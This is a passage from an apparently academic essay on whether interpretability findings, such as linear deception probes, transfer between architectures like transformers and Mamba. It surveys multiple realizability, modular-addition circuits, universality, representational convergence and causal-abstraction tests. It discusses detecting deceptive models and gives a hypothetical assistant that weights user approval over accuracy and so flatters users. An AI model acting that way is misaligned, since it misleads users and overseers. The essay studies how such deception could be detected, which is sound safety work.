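Carl Craver and other philosophers known as the new mechanists consider such disagreements normal. They define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organized to produce some phenomenon, and mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing, for example, is one step in a circuit, but it also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Craver has argued that whether two mechanisms belong to the same type depends partly on convention. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability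 Needs Philosophy*. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and hold that the best way to divide it up depends on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception.

Mechanists reply that researchers group mechanisms by the features that matter for some purpose, and that a generalization about such a group transfers to systems that share those features but may fail elsewhere. Neuroscience and other sciences rely on generalizations like this, so the lack of a law covering every possible deceiver is no reason to distrust one that covers many. Kim would grant this much, since he accepted local sciences. For deception, one local science might cover models trained only to predict text and another might cover models trained further with rewards, each including both transformers and state-space models.

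The reply's weakness is that a purpose cannot make two systems alike. Colin Klein gives the example of brittleness. Engineers have good reason to group brittle steel with brittle glass, but most of what materials scientists discover about brittle steel isn't true of glass. Similarly, a developer may badly need a category of deception that covers every architecture, but that need isn't evidence that its members have anything else in common. The reply is more convincing if researchers use purposes only to choose among similarities they have already found.

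Aizawa and Carl Gillett add that scientists do not follow a fixed rule when one capacity turns out to have two mechanisms. Sometimes they split the capacity into two kinds and drop the original, and sometimes they keep it and accept that it is multiply realized. Aizawa and Gillett argue that the history is more complicated even for memory, which has many subtypes and looks like a clear case of splitting. Safety researchers could reasonably do both, keeping "deception" as a single category when they write policies and splitting it when they build probes.

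### Learning the rules from one chessboard

Sam McGrath and Jacob Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, accept multiple realizability but deny that it makes the study of any one implementation uninformative. They argue that it supports what they call ontological autonomy, which means that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state. In their view it does not imply methodological autonomy, the claim that psychologists can and must study the mind without studying the brain, although people often infer this too.

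Mechanists answer with an example from chess. People can play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so no physical property defines a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules has nothing to learn from the shape of the pieces, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from it. If all the pieces in the front row are the same size and shape, they probably move the same way. That clue is just as useful even though coconuts may not provide it. Researchers studying a mind or a neural network are in the same position as the person watching.

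McGrath and Russin find the same mistaken inference, in reverse, in Bechtel and Mundale's paper. Bechtel and Mundale argue that multiple realization of mental states would make neuroscience irrelevant to psychology, and that because neuroscience is clearly relevant, mental states are not multiply realized. McGrath and Russin agree that neuroscience is relevant but deny that multiple realization would make it irrelevant. They also doubt that describing mental states and brain states at the same grain can save the claim that the two are identical once artificial networks are included. To say that a network and a person have the same "brain area", someone would have to define the area entirely by what it does. An area defined that way could itself have many realizers, which is what Putnam and Fodor said about mental states.

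As with Block's examples, some of what the observer learns transfers better than the rest. The rule that front-row pieces move forward one square at a time still holds when the game is played on the beach with coconuts. Knowing that pawns are the short pieces in the wooden set doesn't help the observer there.

But the analogy assumes that both boards are being used for chess. Someone who learned the rules from one board would be wrong about nearly everything if people were playing draughts on the other, even though both games have a front row of identical pieces. Researchers comparing two networks start from similar behaviour and have to find out whether the underlying rules are the same. McGrath and Russin show that a transformer can be a source of good hypotheses about other architectures, but they don't show that those hypotheses are true.

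### Two ways to add hours

Researchers can compare mechanisms much more exactly in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the clock starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this kind of addition with 59 "hours" instead of 12. They described two algorithms, both of which can be illustrated with 12 hours.

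Each algorithm first places the numbers on a circle. The number a gets the angle 30° × a, which the network stores as its cosine and sine. So 10, at 300°, becomes (0.50, −0.87), and 3, at 90°, becomes (0, 1).

The clock algorithm adds the angles. Since the network has only coordinates to work with, it uses two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

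For 10 and 3, the first gives 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50. The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°, the position of 1. The network scores each possible answer by how close its position is to this point and outputs the one with the highest score.

Each term in these identities multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and attention can do that multiplication. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to weight every position equally. These networks learned another method, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), inside the circle at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the right answer. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is also at 15°. 6 and 7 also add up to 1, but their midpoint is at 195°, on the opposite side. The midpoints of all the pairs with the same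 answer therefore lie along one line through the centre, and the areas closest to each line look like two opposite slices of pizza. Doubling the angle brings the two slices together, since 2 × 15° is 30° and 2 × 195° is 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. A network can approximately double the angle using absolute values, which its ordinary layers compute easily.

The two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

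clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 0 and 1, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for numbers directly opposite each other. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a pizza network with a single circle can't distinguish them.

Trained networks get around this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a fixed-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it reached 91%. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the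 numbers. Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions and found a sharp boundary between networks that resembled the pizza and those that resembled the clock.

This looks like strong evidence against transfer, because a modest change to the architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm even though the task and training data were the same.

### One algorithm or two?

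McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. In the earlier example of 10 + 3 on a twelve-hour clock, dividing 10 and 3 by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, so the answer must leave 1 and is therefore 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing them by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Since 5 leaves 1 when divided by 4, the answer must also be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

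This works because 12 is 3 × 4 and those factors have no common divisor. Since 59 is prime, a network cannot split it up like this, but McCracken and colleagues argue that it does something similar with approximate groups. Each neuron is active for a group of answers that are close together on one circle. On another circle, the same answers are scattered, so another set of neurons rules out most of them. If the network uses frequencies f₁, f₂, …, fₘ, one for each circle, its score for answer k out of n is roughly

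cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πfₘ(k − a − b)/n).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, while a wrong answer might score high on one circle but is unlikely to do so on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for the right answer to score clearly above the rest grows only logarithmically with n.

They tested this on networks with one to four layers, both transformers and multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as predicted. In the perceptrons, they could replace every neuron with a fitted combination of waves and keep perfect accuracy. When n was 66, which is not prime, every design favoured frequencies that produce exact groups. The fit was looser in the later layers of deeper transformers, where they had to add a second type of wave to describe the neurons.

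The clock and the pizza could still have been different ways of carrying out the same plan. Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that trained networks hardly differ even in how they carry it out. They examined the first layer after attention, where the two algorithms should diverge. The supposed clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues published, had the same flat disc of midpoints as the pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a true clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A perceptron that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead. They count the torus as part of the same family of shapes because a linear projection turns it into the disc.

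Over hundreds of training runs, the fixed-attention and ordinary networks were very similar, though a statistical test could still tell them apart. The new analysis also leaves in place what Zhong and colleagues observed when they removed circles, which is that one network failed on particular pairs and the other did not. So whether the two networks have the same mechanism depends on what someone compares:

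| What is compared | Fixed and ordinary attention | What a researcher could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Same | The right answer to any sum |
| Abstract algorithm | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues | The expectation of a few circles that jointly pick out the answer |
| Shape of first-layer activity | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The kind of pattern to look for |
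| Errors after removing circles | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues | Little about which sums will fail |
| Frequencies and weights | Usually different, even between two runs of one design | Almost nothing |

The table could have more rows, because a step in a mechanism can have its own mechanism. Zhong and colleagues checked the relevant layer's output for every input and established that the pizza networks double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines how that layer does the doubling.

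The agreement is also limited. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but Zhong and colleagues, using a strict criterion, counted only 34% of their one-layer networks as circular. All these networks also learned only modular addition. According to work by Feucht and colleagues, described in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B reuses a general base-10 addition mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August. Someone who had studied only the small networks would probably have looked for a circuit that adds modulo 12.

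### The grain a safety check needs

Two networks nearly always match if they are described coarsely enough, but a safety check may depend on details that the coarse description omits. Suppose someone wants a linear probe that reads off the answer a network is about to give. In a true clock network, the probe can read the answer's position on the circle as soon as the network has added the angles. In a pizza network, the midpoints for 0 + 1 and 6 + 7 are on opposite sides of the centre, though both sums equal 1 modulo 12. A linear probe that gives both midpoints a high score must also give a high score to the centre, where 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 lie, so it will make mistakes on those sums, which equal 8 and 10. The probe therefore fails to transfer even though both networks use the same abstract algorithm. It would work on the pizza network only in a later layer, after the doubling.

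A probe for deception carries the same risk, because it needs the networks to share the geometry of their activations as well as an algorithm. A developer who wants assurance about untested situations also needs a fine-grained match, because two networks that get every ordinary sum right can fail on different sums after being damaged.

Researchers can measure agreement between models at a chosen level of detail rather than argue about it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation, without anyone having to interpret either model first.

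The mechanists' replies show that a difference in parts is not enough to establish that a finding will fail to transfer, though they don't show that transformers and state-space models deceive in the same way. They also show that the question has no answer until someone specifies how fine-grained the claim is and which systems it covers. "Deception works the same way in Mamba" is too vague to test. A testable version is that in language models trained to predict text, with or without attention, a linear probe can read from the middle layers whether a statement is true. If that turned out to be false of Mamba, a coarser claim might still hold, such as that Mamba represents the truth somewhere and uses it when it deceives. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish networks that converge only on algorithms from networks that converge more strongly, and expect fine-grained findings to transfer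 more readily in the second case.

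## The argument that different networks learn the same things

The mechanists explain what it would take for two networks to share a mechanism, but not why we should expect trained networks to do so. Supporters of the universality hypothesis think similar training pushes networks towards the same features and circuits, so a discovery in one network is a good guide to others.

### From matched units to a periodic table

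In an early test of the idea, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a convolutional image classifier, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. All four reached an accuracy of just under 59%. For each unit in one network, they then searched another network for the unit whose activations correlated best with it. Some units had almost perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1. For others the best match was only about 0.3, which suggests that some features had formed in one network and not the other. In some cases, groups of units matched where single units did not. For example, one network might represent the variety of human faces with six units and another with five.

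Olah and colleagues (2020) extended the claim to circuits in *Zoom In*. They had seen curve detectors in several convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two units can be highly correlated and still represent different things, such as fur and the shape of a dog. If universality held in the strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They allowed for cases in between, where some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others from scratch.

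Strong universality means that the same features and circuits appear in every network. Weak universality requires only shared principles, which networks may implement with different features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found something close to the weak form. They trained small networks of several architectures to combine the operations of a mathematical group, such as the turns of a clock hand or the ways of reordering a set of cards. The networks consistently learned one algorithm, which represents each operation as a matrix. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and each network used an arbitrary selection of them. For modular addition, these sets correspond to the circles of the clock and pizza networks. A researcher who had studied one network would therefore know all the parts that another might contain, but could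 not predict which ones it had.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models that process computer code. Both had circuits for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently from layer to layer. With only two models, the study cannot show whether architecture, data or the random seed caused the difference. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues from results on small transformers that models from two training runs learn the same features, with activations that differ only by a rotation. If so, probes and steering vectors should transfer better than findings about individual weights, once researchers correct for the rotation.

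### Why hard tasks might leave few solutions

The most obvious reason to expect convergence, and the one Block would give, is that networks share data and a task. But two networks can need the same information and still represent it differently. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, try to solve this problem with the contravariance principle. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike those systems are likely to be.

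They count task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. If S stands for the set of solutions, then

S(A) ⊆ S(B).

Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins compare the networks that can do the harder task to fins, which evolved in several lineages and are alike in the ways that matter for swimming.

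Cao and Yamins describe the principle as a tautology, and it guarantees little about how similar networks will be. Even if only two designs can do a hard task, the two might have very little in common. They also expect different solutions from "a completely different class of mechanisms", and it is disputed whether a network without attention belongs to a different class. The principle is more useful as advice about experiments. Easy tasks can have many unrelated solutions, so comparing networks on easy tasks will tend to exaggerate how much the networks differ. On this view, the contrast between the clock and pizza algorithms is weak evidence about language models, because adding two small numbers constrains a network far less than predicting text does.

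Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if the individual units match, apart from their scale. Yamins and Nayebi show that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers can force strong alignment at the earlier one. A common type of unit outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs alone, so its response has a kink at zero. A linear map that loses no information cannot remove a kink. If the networks agree both before and after these units act, their kinks must therefore be in the same places, which means that the units match. The result is a lower bound:

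share of units that match ≥ m/d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of that design must use there to do the task. If a task requires 800 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 80% of them must match. Harder tasks have a larger m.

By a second theorem, two networks that agree at their final layer and have no redundant units also agree at every earlier layer, except in vanishingly rare cases. Real networks may well have redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi reply that larger models keep getting better, which suggests that those models use their extra units, but they leave the question to future experiments. They also leave open whether training favours the rare exceptions.

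For transformers, the theorems predict matching units inside the multilayer perceptrons and matching attention heads, but only weak alignment in the residual stream. Researchers usually apply probes and steering vectors to the residual stream, so even this optimistic theory supports transferring a vector only through a fitted map, not unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi expect the reasoning to extend to convolutional and recurrent networks. But their proofs compare corresponding steps in two networks, and it is not obvious which step in Mamba corresponds to an attention layer.

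### Details that stop mattering

Contravariance explains similarity by ruling out the alternatives. Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, has proposed an explanation in which the alternatives survive but the differences between them stop mattering. It comes from an older use of the word "universality". As a liquid and its vapour approach a critical temperature T_c, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to

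(T_c − T)^β.

The exponent β is about 0.33 for fluids made of very different molecules, and certain magnets lose their magnetization with the same exponent. Physicists explain this by renormalization. They average over small blocks of a material, describe the blocks instead of the molecules, and repeat. Most differences between the materials shrink at each step, until the same large-scale description fits all of them.

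In 2000, Batterman argued that this is how to answer Fodor's puzzle about why such different realizers obey the same laws. It is also a good answer to Kim, because physicists can show, rather than assume, that the molecular differences are irrelevant to the exponent. The number of dimensions does matter, however. In a magnetic film so thin that it is effectively two-dimensional, β can fall to about 0.125. Universalists would like attention to be an irrelevant detail, like the shape of a molecule, but it might be more like the number of dimensions. To settle this in Batterman's way, researchers would need a counterpart of renormalization for neural networks, from which they could derive which features of a design don't matter. Until they have one, his account describes what a good explanation of universality would look like but gives little reason to believe that different networks learn the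 same things.

### One reality behind images and text

Contravariance concerns networks that do the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the bolder proposal that networks that do different tasks with different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In this analogy, a photograph of an elephant and a sentence about one are both shadows of the same animal.

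Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures behind the convergence. The first is contravariance again, since fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it, even when their architectures differ. The third is simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, which should stop a large network from using its spare capacity on an elaborate representation of its own.

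They also prove convergence in an idealized world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under their assumptions, the best representation f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Only these frequencies appear on the right-hand side. If each event in the world produced exactly one image and exactly one sentence, the frequencies would be the same for images as for text, so an image network and a text network would learn the same similarities. Colours provide a partial check. When Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, the layout resembled the one they extracted from language models, and both resembled human colour perception.

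Actual images and sentences each leave things out. Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They limit the hypothesis to systems that perform well at many tasks, because a specialized system might do better with shortcuts. They also admit that people may cause some of the convergence by favouring designs that suit existing hardware or imitate human reasoning. Similarity caused by these choices could disappear if developers' preferences changed.

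### Scoring agreement by nearest neighbours

Two networks' coordinates are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues check whether both networks put the same items close together. For each item, they find its k nearest neighbours in each network and compute

score = (number of neighbours in common) / k,

then average over all the items. Here is an invented example with five words and k = 2:

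| Word | Neighbours in network A | Neighbours in network B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 1 |
| car | lorry, cat | lorry, wolf | 0.5 |
| lorry | car, cat | car, wolf | 0.5 |

The average is 0.8, but two unrelated networks would average 0.5. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the average for unrelated networks with n items is k/(n − 1), which here is 2/4. The score also ignores order and distance. Network B could put the vehicles ten times further from the animals, and the score would still be 0.8 as long as each word kept the same two neighbours.

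Huh and colleagues applied the measure, with k = 10, to 78 image models, 17 transformers and 61 convolutional networks. Models that did well on a wide range of other visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. Most of the convolutional networks had trained on unusual image collections, many of them synthetic, so the strong models may have been mostly transformers. The result therefore may not show convergence across architectures.

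Huh and colleagues then compared language models with image models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the score reached only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, though still far below 1. The researchers leave open whether the gap is noise or a major difference.

### Inflated scores and local agreement

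Gröger and colleagues identify two ways such scores can rise without convergence. Some measures give wider networks a higher score by chance alone. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks give 900 comparisons, and the highest of 900 chance scores can be high. Since more capable models are usually wider and deeper, they can look more alike simply because they are bigger.

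Their correction is to shuffle the data so that captions no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles yield a threshold τ that unrelated data exceed only about 5% of the time. If s is the original score and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities among all the items at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed at about 0.85. Further tests showed that the networks agreed on which items were close together but not on how far apart they were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise objects that the link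 between performance and similarity holds only for the nearest-neighbour measure.

This matters because a linear probe depends on the overall layout. Rolling up a paper map keeps neighbouring towns close together, but a flat cut that separated north from south no longer does. Similarly, two networks could give every statement the same neighbours even though a single direction separates true from false in only one of them.

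Another objection, from *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), is that measures based on correlation cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state accompanies two different things, correlations alone cannot settle whether it represents the first, the second, or either one. Two networks with perfectly matched "deception" features might both be detecting the strained style that can mislead a single probe, rather than deception. As a remedy, the paper suggests studying how a network uses a representation to carry out a task.

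### Moving concepts between models

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, took a step in this direction. They asked whether models agree about how changes in their activations affect what they produce. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small nudge at one layer changes the final layer, averaged over many passages of text. If J is the matrix of these average effects and u is the vector that the output layer uses to score the word "elephant", then

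v = Jᵀu

is the direction at the earlier layer that most strongly promotes "elephant", either immediately or later in the text. The vectors for all the words make up the model's Jacobian space.

Murphy and Brostow compared these spaces in 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance. Agreement between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. But the output vectors u alone scored 0.64, so much of the final agreement may come from how the models store their vocabulary.

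The causal tests are more impressive. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer vectors for 300 other words. They also checked the side effects, since a vector that pushes a model towards "dog" should boost "puppy" more than "carburetor". In late layers, the side effects of the transferred vectors correlated at 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vectors. An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 0.78.

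Vectors from language models also worked in models that handle images. Murphy and Brostow gave Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, an image of two dogs side by side and added a transferred "elephant minus dog" vector to one half. Its output described an elephant in that half only. Across many such pairs of objects, this worked in 92% of tests. In the image generator SDXL, transferred vectors replaced the object named in the prompt in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors. The hardest test used 19 image classifiers that had never trained on text. Steering worked in both directions for all 437 pairings with language models, but it was only 20–23% as strong as steering with the receiving model's own vectors.

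These results are good evidence that a concept can survive a change of training data and task. They are much weaker evidence about architecture, because all the networks that supplied or received the vectors were transformers, including the text encoders through which Murphy and Brostow steered SDXL. Later sections cover direct comparisons with Mamba.

### From concepts to goals

Suppose universalists are right about concepts. It still does not follow that networks converge on goals. A simple model of choice separates the two. Let φ(o) be a list of features that a system uses to represent a possible outcome o, and let w be the weight it gives to each one. The system chooses the action whose expected outcome has the highest value of

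w·φ(o).

Two assistants could have the same features φ, with one feature for whether a report is accurate and another for whether the user will like it. If one assistant gives most of the weight to accuracy and the other to approval, only the second will flatter a user who has made a mistake. The evidence for convergence concerns φ. Further training could in principle change the weights w and leave φ almost untouched, by rewarding different choices in the same situations.

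In practice, the separation between a network's concepts and its goals is unlikely to be perfect. Yamins and Nayebi cite studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed a language model's top layers, which fits the idea that training can change what a network does without rebuilding its concepts. But Huh and colleagues found that image models trained with captions agreed less with language models after fine-tuning on image classification, so a new objective can also disturb the representation. Murphy and Brostow found a gap between representation and use, in that image models trained without labels resembled language models in their activations but not in their Jacobian spaces. This is an imperfect analogy for a difference in goals, because those image models have no word-like outputs and the comparison relied on classifiers that the researchers added.

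Contravariance gives less reason to expect networks to share goals than to expect them to share concepts. An assistant that wants to help and an assistant that wants approval might give the same answers throughout training. Harder tasks would require both to know more, but would not distinguish them unless some task rewarded one aim at the expense of the other. Goals may therefore vary most in situations that training never covered, which are the ones that worry safety researchers.

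A universalist can reply that safety checks may work even if goals don't converge. A goal has to be about something, and a system that aims to mislead a user probably needs to represent what is true and what the user believes. Different networks seem to represent facts of this kind similarly. If researchers could map φ from a familiar network to a new one, they would only have to work out w, which is much easier than interpreting the new network from scratch. A deception probe might not need w at all, if a conflict between the model's answer and its representation of the truth is enough to reveal the deception.

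I think this reply is strong for systems that plan explicitly. It is weaker for systems that deceive without representing deception, which Smith and colleagues describe, because such a system may have no w written in terms of concepts that anyone could map.

The universalist can also argue that the machinery for pursuing goals should converge. Yamins and Nayebi cite a proof by Nayebi that if two systems with no redundant parts both perform almost optimally on the same tasks, an invertible map must connect their internal states. But the proof assumes both systems succeed at the same tasks, so it does not settle what either would pursue elsewhere. A more direct test would be to fit a map between two models on ordinary words, then use it to transfer a direction that changes what a model is trying to achieve. Murphy and Brostow's transferred vectors changed which objects the models named, drew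 or recognized, but not their aims. Reinforcement learning might also push different networks towards similar goals, which a later section examines.

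## The view that the test transfers and the location does not

The universality hypothesis predicts that trained networks will turn out alike. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers defend a more cautious position that could hold even if that prediction is wrong. They identify a goal or a deceptive state by the role it plays, specify that role once, and then search each new network for whatever plays it. On this view, there is no reason to expect a deception direction from Llama to work in Mamba. But a test for deception could mean the same thing in both, because the description of the role doesn't refer to layers, attention heads or coordinates.

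### Beliefs and goals defined by what they do

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true, wanting it to be true or intending to make it true. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers who knew the whole proposition would still need to know the model's attitude to it, because a model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might be trying to cause one.

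Chalmers takes the task from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to "solve for the rest", namely Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers starts instead from the computational facts about a network, including its structure, weights, activations and history. He eventually wants a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. The log could have the same form whether or not the program was a transformer.

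To decide what belongs in the log, researchers can ask what information a state carries and how the system uses it. For goals, how the system uses it matters most. Chalmers relies on the principle that a system wants an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. He is willing to say that even a thermostat has a generalized goal that the room be at 70 degrees. With this generalized sense of a goal, researchers can study the goals of AI systems without first settling whether they have minds.

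Current methods fall far short of the project's aims, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. Researchers can train a probe to read from a network whether a square on an Othello board holds a black piece, because they can see the board and label the examples. They have no comparable way to see what goals a network has.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the role of a belief in more detail. They propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

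1. Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, what researchers read from the representation is mostly true.
2. Coherence: the readings are logically consistent and survive rephrasing. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup.
3. Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
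4. Use: the model relies on the representation to decide what to output.

Meeting one requirement is not enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40–60% of the time once the test included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is also not enough, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent as one that tracks "this is true". Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. Researchers could accept a representation that sits in different layers for different sentences, as long as they had a rule for where to look.

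Use is the hardest requirement to test. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the representation. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model whether it is trying to inform people or mislead them. Researchers can't predict how the output should change unless they know what the model is trying to do, so a test for beliefs also needs a hypothesis about goals.

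### Swapping states to test an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way to state and test such a hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z.

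The researcher begins with a guess at the algorithm. Here the guess is that the network first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. A very small network could do this with two hidden units:

h₁ = x + y + 3z

h₂ = x + y − z

output = (h₁ + h₂) / 2

Neither unit holds S by itself. The researcher therefore needs a map from the state of the network to the variables of the algorithm:

S = (h₁ + 3h₂) / 4

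z = (h₁ − h₂) / 4

The researcher then performs an interchange intervention. She runs the network on one input, replaces the value of S with its value from a run on another input, converts S and z back into h₁ and h₂, and runs the rest of the network.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | S | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 27 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 1, 2, 3 with S from 4, 5, 6 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

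The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12, and the network outputs 12. Copying h₁ alone from the second run would have given 13.5, which matches nothing in the algorithm.

One match proves little, however. If the researcher had unknowingly swapped y + z instead, the result would have been 1 + 11, which is also 12. Taking the replacement from (4, 5, 7) separates the two hypotheses, because swapping x + y still gives 12 but swapping y + z gives 13. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

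accuracy = (swaps where network and algorithm give the same output) / (swaps tried).

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this score to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) counts 100% as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate. With only two possible outputs, guessing would score about 50%.

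The same test works on a network with a different design. A recurrent network might read the numbers one at a time and keep a running total, so its hidden state after the second number is x + y. If a researcher replaces that state with the one from (4, 5, 6) just before the network reads the 3, the output should again be 12. The researcher has to look in a different place and at a different moment, but the algorithm and the standard for passing are the same.

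A test for deception could follow the same steps. Suppose a model has to say whether a claim is true. Let T be 1 if the model takes the claim to be true, and let D be 1 if it intends to mislead. The proposed algorithm answers "true" when exactly one of them is 1. A researcher then takes the value of T from a run on a false claim and inserts it into a run on a true one. An honest model should switch its answer from "true" to "false", and a deceptive model from "false" to "true". This addresses the difficulty Herrmann and Levinstein raise, because the algorithm includes a variable for what the model is trying to do.

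Geiger and colleagues tested whether two architectures implemented a proposed algorithm for deciding how two sentences are logically related, for instance whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm compares matching phrases and then combines the results. BERT, a transformer, was right 88% of the time and partly implemented the algorithm. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was right only 46% of the time and showed no sign of it. Researchers can therefore apply one test to both designs. But the results are little evidence about whether recurrent networks reason differently, because the LSTM had not learned the task. It also started from random weights, whereas BERT had already learned from a large body of text.

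### A network that cannot do the task can still pass

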